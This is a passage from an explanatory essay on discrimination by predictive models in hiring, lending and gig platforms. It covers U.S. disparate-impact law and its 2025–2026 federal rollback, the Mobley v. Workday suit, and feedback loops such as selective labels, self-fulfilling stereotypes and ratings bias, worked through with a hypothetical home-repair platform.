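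The worker has to prove the third step, but the employer has nearly all the evidence. The platform holds the training records, knows which inputs it tried, and can retrain the model cheaply. The worker has to survive a motion to dismiss, which Liu never did against Uber, then obtain the data through the court and pay an expert to build a rival model. Developers commonly train several models before choosing one, so a firm's notes on the models it discarded may be the best evidence a worker can get. California's 2025 rules on automated hiring tools help a little, because they make a firm's testing for bias, or its failure to test, relevant to a claim.

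A firm that voluntarily searches for a less discriminatory model also takes a legal risk. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. If courts accepted that, a platform that chose the second model because it kept more of group B could face a claim from the group A workers it dropped. Yet an employer can lose at the third step for refusing that same model. As with the choice of training method, the platform is safer if it chooses the model before scoring anyone, and it should record why that model predicts good repairs at least as well.

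### What Washington has changed

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to deprioritize disparate impact enforcement. In a passage of the order that the Justice Department quotes, he objected to a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups' outcomes differ. The EEOC then stopped pursuing charges based only on disparate impact.

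Several agencies have since repealed their disparate-impact rules under Title VI of the 1964 Act, which forbids racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The Justice Department did so in December 2025. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). In July the Education Department announced that it would treat school policies as discriminatory only if the discrimination was intentional, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports. The repeals matter because only the agencies could enforce these rules, since the Supreme Court decided in 2001 that private people cannot sue to enforce them.

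The rules for lenders have changed similarly. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, but since 21 July 2026 the federal rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act no longer include the "effects test", the credit version of disparate impact. Suppose an accurate model on a site like Prosper turns away more Black borrowers, and the lender could easily have used a less harmful one. A rejected borrower would have to persuade a court that the Act itself covers disparate impact, which the Supreme Court has not settled.

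In employment, the main change is the Office of Legal Counsel's 9 June 2026 opinion to the EEOC, which declared the commission's guidelines unconstitutional. On 30 June the EEOC rescinded two nearly 40-year-old documents, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). It has also voted to withdraw its guidance on arrest and conviction records. Effective 31 July, the federal personnel office removed the 1978 guidelines from its hiring regulations, though NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* notes that federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures.

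Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has submitted its plan to rescind the 1978 guidelines for White House review. The commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but no final rule had appeared when the National Law Review described the plan. Repeal would remove the federal instruction to check performance measures for bias, which is the guidelines' most useful provision for anyone who trains a model on ratings.

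### The government's case and the replies

The Office of Legal Counsel begins with the text of Title VII, which forbids treating people worse "because of" race or sex and so seems to concern motives. It also argues that nearly every job requirement affects some protected group more than others, so employers who fear lawsuits will start counting people by race and may adopt quotas. It cites New Haven's decision to discard its firefighters' exam, which led to *Ricci*. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and the office concludes that the government may not push employers to do so either.

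It also complains about paperwork. For a study of whether a test predicts performance, the 1978 guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation.

Under the office's reading, an unequal result matters only as a clue to hidden intent. An employer only has to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and diploma requirements count as job-related from the start. The worker must prove that the practice itself caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative exists. The office draws support from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

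Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that Title VII does not require racial proportionality and that the opinion offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. Disparate impact also has a firmer basis than a court's reading of "because of", since Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991.

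Kim and Johnson have the better argument on the statute. Congress wrote "necessity", and a merely convenient practice is not necessary in the ordinary sense. The 1991 Act's stated purpose was also to restore the meaning "business necessity" had before *Wards Cove*. The idea that disparate impact only detects hidden intent fits badly with *Griggs*, because the lower courts in that case had found no discriminatory intent. The office answers that the risk of such intent was serious. That is fair given the date of Duke Power's test, but the Court did not base its decision on that risk. The constitutional question is more open. The justices declined in *Ricci* to decide whether disparate impact is compatible with equal protection, and *Callais* suggests that some justices would favor a narrower rule.

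The two readings treat the home-repair platform differently:

| Why the model marks group B down | With the 1978 guidelines | On the Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Real effect on repairs | The defence succeeds if the cutoff fits the job | The defence succeeds |
| Accurate group inference, through proxies | It succeeds unless the worker offers a better individual test | It succeeds unless that test also costs no more |
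| Mistaken belief | It fails if the study compares the groups | It probably succeeds at step two, but a corrected model is an easy alternative |
| Copied customer prejudice | It fails if the worker shows that the ratings are biased | It may succeed if nobody looks into the ratings, but openly serving customers' prejudice is intentional discrimination |

### What remains in force

The opinion did not amend Title VII, and it binds only the EEOC, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains. Workers can still sue, and judges will decide what "business necessity" means, so relying on the opinion is risky for employers. Title VII protects employers who follow the EEOC's own written interpretations in good faith, but the EEOC did not write this opinion. Former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell. *The Office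 of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026), by the civil rights group Advancing Justice – AAJC, says employers must still address unjustified disparities.

But workers lose the help of EEOC investigators, who can demand an employer's records before anyone goes to court. A worker acting alone has to plead a convincing case without those records.

The Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. A statistical gap alone is not enough to prove a claim, and defendants must have room to explain the valid interest their policy serves. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed deleting its disparate impact regulation and leaving the matter to the courts. The Court's decision would still apply if the regulation were deleted.

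The Act covers home loans and appraisals, so it applies to the model that valued a house in a mostly Black neighbourhood at $270,000 because buyers' prejudice had taken $30,000 off its price. A claim over that $30,000 would probably fail, because the lender has a valid interest in knowing what the house would sell for, and a valuation of $300,000 would not serve that interest as well. The owner would have a stronger claim against the model that valued the house at $250,000 because it relied on sales in a poorer district. More suitable sales data would be a more accurate and less harmful alternative.

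State law has become more important as federal enforcement has shrunk. On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable and that they will keep enforcing them. The guidance covers housing, lending, employment, education and health care (National Fair Housing Alliance [NFHA], 2026). In December 2025, New Jersey adopted rules that explain how disparate impact works under its own discrimination law, including for employers' automated tools. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating, or to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected trait.

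Colorado went further in 2024 with a law requiring developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but its legislature postponed the law before it took effect. In December 2025, President Trump singled out the law in an executive order on state AI laws, arguing that it might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects. For the home-repair platform, whether a corrected result is false depends on whether the model is supposed to predict ratings or the quality of repairs.

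### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American test of these rules on hiring software is Derek Mobley's suit against Workday, whose software many employers use to process job applications. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports that Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him on all three grounds. He had applied unsuccessfully for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used the software.

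Workday replied that it does not hire anyone for its customers. In 2024 the judge dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed, on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent when its software rejects or recommends applicants. In 2025 she allowed the age claim to go forward as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants over 40 can join.

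Workday also argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this "odd" because the company is based in California and its argument seemed to expose it to the laws of every state and country where applicants live. In June 2026 she ruled that Workday must face the California claims (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates.

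To win, Mobley has to show that the software, as opposed to the employers' own choices or the mix of jobs, causes the disparity. Totals across employers can mislead, as they did for graduate admissions at Berkeley. Suppose two employers use the same tool, and it treats older and younger applicants identically at each:

| Employer | Older applicants who pass | Younger applicants who pass |
|---|---|---|
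| Senior posts, 5% pass | 40 of 800 | 10 of 200 |
| Junior posts, 30% pass | 60 of 200 | 240 of 800 |
| Both | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) |

Age makes no difference to anyone's chances at either employer, even though younger applicants do two and a half times as well in the totals. Mobley's experts will need pass rates for comparable applicants to the same jobs. They will also have to separate the software's recommendations from requirements that each employer set, such as a minimum number of years in a similar post. If they find a gap, its cause will matter for the defence. A tool that learned from recruiters' past choices may have copied their prejudice, in which case its accuracy in predicting those choices is weak evidence of who could do the job.

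The age claim follows different rules. The federal age discrimination law excuses a practice based on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to prove than business necessity, and a worker cannot win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. Two appeals courts outside California have also held that this law's disparate impact rule protects employees but not applicants. But the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age out of its opinion, because classifications by age, unlike those by race, are not suspect under the Constitution. Mobley's race claim is more exposed because, if judges adopted the office's reading, Workday would have to show only that its scores plausibly help employers find suitable staff, and Mobley would have to produce an alternative model that works just as well.

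## How each case changes once the model is in use

An audit or lawsuit usually examines a model's decisions from a past period. Meanwhile, the firm may retrain the model on newer records, which depend partly on the old model's choices about who got interviews, loans or jobs. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* warns that training on such records can create feedback loops that reinforce past inequities. Whether a gap between groups closes, persists or widens depends on its cause.

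### A mistake the model never discovers

Suppose the home-repair platform starts to offer boiler repairs. It knows from thousands of jobs that group A's plumbers fix a boiler on the first visit 60% of the time. Group B's plumbers are equally good, but the platform has no record of their boiler work, so it gives them five trial jobs. After that, the model sends every boiler job to the group with the higher success rate so far.

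The chance that two or fewer of the five trial jobs succeed is

0.4⁵ + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ + 10 × 0.6² × 0.4³ = 0.317

or about 32%. In that case the model puts group B's success rate at 40% or lower and sends every later job to group A. Group B never gets a sixth job, so the estimate never changes, however often the platform retrains the model.

Good luck has a less lasting effect. If all five trial jobs succeed, the model sends group B every job, and the group's record drifts back towards 60% as ordinary results come in. If a bad run then takes the record below 60%, the model permanently stops sending group B boiler jobs.

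Group B can lose out even if it is the better group. If its true success rate were 70%, there would still be a 16% chance that two or fewer of its trial jobs succeeded, and the platform would then lose one successful repair in every ten without knowing it. A calibration audit would not reveal this, because the predictions for group A are accurate and group B has no new jobs to check.

A firm sees outcomes only for the people it selects, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. Some hiring tools make the problem worse by recording every applicant who did not get an interview as a failure, so past refusals count against later applicants.

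### Paying to find out

The remedy is exploration: giving some people a chance because the model has little data on them. A common method ranks each option by the top of its margin of error instead of by its estimate. After two successes in five jobs, group B's estimated rate is 40%, but the margin of error is about 43 points, so the top of the range is 83%. That is higher than group A's well-established 60%, so group B gets another job. If group B's true rate were 40%, the top of its range would fall below 60% after about 24 jobs, and the model would stop choosing it. By then, customers would have had about five more failed repairs than if group A had done those jobs.

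Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, compared two models that predicted whether an interview would end in a hire, using 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Both models learned from 2016 and 2017 applications, selected from those made between 2018 and April 2019, and updated after every 100 applicants. The ordinary model picked the applicants with the highest predictions, while the exploring model added a bonus for applicants whose traits were rare in its training data. About 13% of applicants were Black or Hispanic.

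| Who chose | Black and Hispanic share of interviews | Interviews that end in a hire |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models found stronger candidates than the recruiters did, but the ordinary one more than halved the share of interviews that went to Black and Hispanic applicants. When the researchers gave the ordinary model a quota that matched the applicant pool, its hire rate fell to about 10%, because it had to take roughly one Black or Hispanic applicant from each batch regardless of the batch's strength.

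The researchers estimated these hire rates from old records rather than a live trial. When a model picked someone the recruiters had rejected, the researchers inferred the outcome from similar applicants who did get interviews. This would overstate the models' hire rates if recruiters had spotted weaknesses that the data do not show. But the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the people chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, so the recruiters probably had no such insight.

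Li and colleagues also simulated a model's estimates becoming outdated. They made Black applicants steadily stronger during 2018, until any of them would have been hired if interviewed. The exploring model adjusted quickly and eventually chose almost only Black applicants. The ordinary model took much longer but did adjust, probably because it still chose a few Black applicants, whereas the boiler model gave group B no work at all.

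The exploring model could give applicants a bonus based partly on race, which would expose an American employer to a disparate treatment claim. Without race, ethnicity and gender among its inputs, the model gave 14% of interviews to Black and Hispanic applicants, still a larger share than the recruiters gave them, and its hire rate fell only slightly.

Exploration corrects a model's predictions of its label, and the label here was whether the company made an offer and the applicant accepted it. If the interviewers were prejudiced, extra interviews would only make the model better at predicting their prejudiced decisions.

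### Accurate averages that make themselves true

An accurate group average matters less as a person's own record grows, as it did when applicants took more tests. But the average may change, because people choose which skills to learn partly based on how they expect employers to treat them.

*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) showed how a difference between two otherwise identical groups can sustain itself. In its model, only workers who have already paid for training can do the better-paid work. Employers cannot see who has trained, only each worker's group and the result of an imperfect test.

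Suppose boiler work is worth $1,000 more to a plumber than ordinary work. A training course costs each plumber between $0 and $1,000, counting time and effort, and the costs are spread evenly over that range in both groups. Trained plumbers pass the platform's test 30% of the time and otherwise get an unclear result. Untrained plumbers fail 60% of the time and otherwise get an unclear result. The platform gives boiler work to anyone who is more likely than not to be trained.

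| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share the platform believes to be trained | 60% | 30% |
| Chance that a plumber with an unclear result is trained | 72% | 43% |
| Platform's decision on unclear results | Gives the work | Refuses |
| Chance of boiler work if trained | 100% | 30% |
| Chance of boiler work if untrained | 40% | 0% |
| What the course is worth to a plumber | $600 | $300 |
| Share who find the course worth its cost | 60% | 30% |

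The last row matches the first in both columns, so the outcomes match what the platform believed. Its inference is accurate, and the model would pass a calibration check. But the groups started out identical, and group B trains less only because the platform expects less of it.

Small errors in the platform's belief about group B do not break the pattern. In this example, any belief below about 36% leads back to 30%, and any belief above that leads to 60%. A temporary subsidy that got 40% of group B through the course would therefore close the gap permanently once the platform learned the new figure.

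Coate and Loury point out that no single employer can break such a pattern if workers do not know which employer they will end up with, because they train for the market as a whole. An employer whose staff decide what to learn after joining could test its beliefs by trying a different standard, and so could a platform that hands out most of a city's boiler work.

A rule that requires equal shares of each group to get the better work always ends the stereotype if the test reveals little about training, or if the average worker would find training a bad investment even with the strongest incentive. Otherwise there can be two outcomes. Suppose four in five plumbers belong to group A, and the platform must give boiler work to 76% of each group. Both groups may end up 60% trained. But if the platform still expects less of group B, it can comply by also giving boiler work to a third of the group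 B plumbers who fail the test. An untrained group B plumber then has a 60% chance of getting the work, so the course is worth only $400 and 40% take it. The platform therefore goes on expecting less of group B. Coate and Loury call this a patronizing outcome. *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007) tested the theory in a laboratory and easily reproduced the good outcome. Where the theory predicted the patronizing one, participants invested more than it predicted.

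Low expectations can also lower performance from one day to the next. *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) studied new cashiers in 34 French supermarkets, where a computer program set the shifts and the cashiers could not choose their managers. The managers took a test of how quickly they linked North African names with words for incompetence. When cashiers with North African or sub-Saharan African names worked under managers who made that link more strongly, they were absent more often, scanned items more slowly and seldom stayed past the end of a shift, and they earned 2.5% less as a result. The cashiers did not report that these managers disliked them. The managers seem to have interacted with them less, and cashiers worked better under managers who engaged with them.

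On average, minority cashiers served about as many customers as other cashiers, but under unbiased managers they served 9% more than the others. Working under unbiased managers moved the typical minority cashier from the 53rd percentile of performance to the 79th. Glover and colleagues did not observe hiring decisions directly, but they conclude that the chain probably sets a higher hiring standard for minority applicants to offset their lower output under biased managers.

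A model trained on scanning speed would learn the same pattern. The label is objective in that it doesn't depend on customers' opinions, but managers still affect it. The model would accurately predict how minority applicants will perform in stores as they are run now, so those applicants would need a better CV to get the same score. Comparing the same cashiers' speed under different managers would reveal the problem, and changing how those managers behave would fix it.

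### Prejudice that more data confirms

Customers who mark group B down keep doing so in the next batch of ratings, so retraining reproduces the gap and trial jobs only make the estimate of it more precise.

The model's ranking adds to the harm. Group B's plumbers have lower predicted ratings, so they appear lower in the list, get fewer jobs and collect fewer reviews. The model gives less weight to a plumber's own record when there are fewer reviews, which makes the best plumbers in group B the hardest to identify. Suppose a typical group A plumber has 60 reviews and a typical group B plumber has 15. If individual ratings vary as much as in the earlier examples, a group A plumber whose ratings average 0.2 stars above the group's gets credit for about 0.14 stars, and a group B plumber with the same lead gets credit for about 0.07.

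The loop is stronger if the platform trains on bookings, because customers tend to book whoever is at the top of the list. Suppose that in every 100 searches, customers book the first plumber listed 10 times and the second 5 times, but are 20% less likely to book a plumber from group B than an equally good one from group A. While the platform lists plumbers in random order, group A averages 7.5 bookings and group B averages 6. The model learns this and puts group A first. Bookings are now 10 and 4, so the gap has grown from 20% to 60%. If customers then lost their prejudice, bookings would be 10 and 5, and a model that didn't account for list position would still put group A first.

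The platform can break this loop by recording list position as an input, or by shuffling the list for a small share of searches. Addressing the penalty in the ratings themselves requires a different label, such as the thumbs ratings that replaced stars on the home-services platform.

### Fair ratings and uneven attention

Ratings can produce discrimination even when every customer rates honestly. An early draft of *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets* (Che, Kim and Zhong, 2019) presents a theoretical model with two groups of sellers of equal quality. Each seller's work is either good or bad and switches between them at random. Ratings are also good or bad, and each sale gives a chance to correct a rating that has become wrong. Buyers see only the rating and the seller's group.

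Suppose buyers happen to pay more attention to well-rated sellers in group A. Those sellers make more sales, so a seller whose work has got worse loses the good rating sooner. The chance that a seller with a good rating still does good work is

1 − δ / (2δ + αs)

where δ is the rate at which sellers change, α is the chance that a sale corrects a wrong rating, and s is the seller's rate of sales. If δ is 0.1 a month and α is one half, a good rating is right 92% of the time for sellers with two sales a month and 78% of the time for sellers with one sale every two months. Buyers are therefore right to trust a good rating more in group A, and their extra attention keeps it more reliable. Group A's well-rated sellers are harder to book because more buyers want them, so buyers do equally well with either group and none has a reason to switch.

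Badly rated sellers do not diverge in this way, because extra attention also makes a bad rating more reliable. This puts buyers off, and the sellers lose the extra attention.

Equal treatment is also a possible outcome in the model, but a small shift in attention can sometimes upset it. The unequal outcome exists only when the number of buyers is in a middle range. With very few buyers, buyers learn little about anyone from ratings, and with very many, ratings are accurate for both groups. Che and colleagues do not show that any real market works like this, but their model suggests that removing prejudice from ratings may not be enough, and that a platform could help by inspecting more work from sellers whom buyers neglect.

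### Real effects that the model creates

A real effect is stable if using the model can't change its cause, such as a warehouse worker's height. A difference in experience is less stable, because workers gain experience from the jobs the platform assigns them.

In the version of the platform where each year of experience adds 0.02 stars, group A's plumbers start with 10 years of experience and group B's with 5, a gap of 0.1 stars. If the model keeps group A fully employed and gives group B half as much work, then after five years group A has 15 years of experience and group B has 7.5, and the gap is 0.15 stars. Every prediction was accurate. Group B's lack of experience may have begun with firms that refused them apprenticeships, but the platform is now adding to that systemic discrimination.

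The gap would close if plumbers stopped improving after 10 years. Group B would then catch up in another 10 years with half the work, or in five years with full work. A cutoff that gave group B no work would leave the gap unchanged.

### When a loop corrects itself

A mistaken belief can correct itself only if the people it harms keep getting chances to disprove it. Onuchic describes research by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici on how this depends on the kind of work. Suppose a firm slightly prefers one of two nearly equal workers. If success stands out, as when a salesperson wins a big client, the firm tries its favourite first, loses confidence when no big client appears, and then gives the other worker a turn, so the early discrimination corrects itself. If only failure stands out, as in routine boiler maintenance, every uneventful month raises the firm's opinion of its favourite. The other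 worker may never get a turn, and the two can end up with very different careers.

The platform could help show which loop is running by giving trial jobs to a random sample of the workers the model rejects. Lenders can do something similar by approving a few low-scoring applicants at random. In the boiler example, about 50 trial jobs would usually be enough to distinguish a true success rate of 60% from the 40% the model predicts. But *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* cautions that people may find randomization repugnant in some settings, and the platform should not send a plumber it has reason to think is dangerous.

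Where trial jobs are impossible, the workshop's report suggests comparing people just above and just below the cutoff, who were nearly alike when the model scored them. A year later, the platform could ask both groups to do a repair and have it inspected. If those who missed the cutoff now do worse work, losing the jobs has made them less skilled.

The platform should also track measured quality, such as repeat faults, separately from ratings. These are the results to expect when the model scores group B lower:

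| Cause of the lower score | Trial jobs for rejected workers | Gap in measured quality over time |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief | Better ratings and better work than predicted | None, or smaller than the model assumes |
| Copied customer prejudice | Ratings as predicted, but better work | None, unless lost jobs start to cost group B experience |
| Accurate group average | As predicted on average, with some workers much better | Steady |
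| Real effect from outside | As predicted | Steady |
| Real effect that the model creates | As predicted | Widens after launch |

Neither measure can identify a gap like the one in the training example, where group B trains less because the platform expects less of them. Trial jobs would match the predictions and the gap would hold steady, just as they would if the difference came from outside the platform. To tell the two causes apart, the platform would have to announce an easier standard for group B's unclear test results in one city, keep to it long enough for plumbers there to decide whether to take the course, and see whether more of group B trained.
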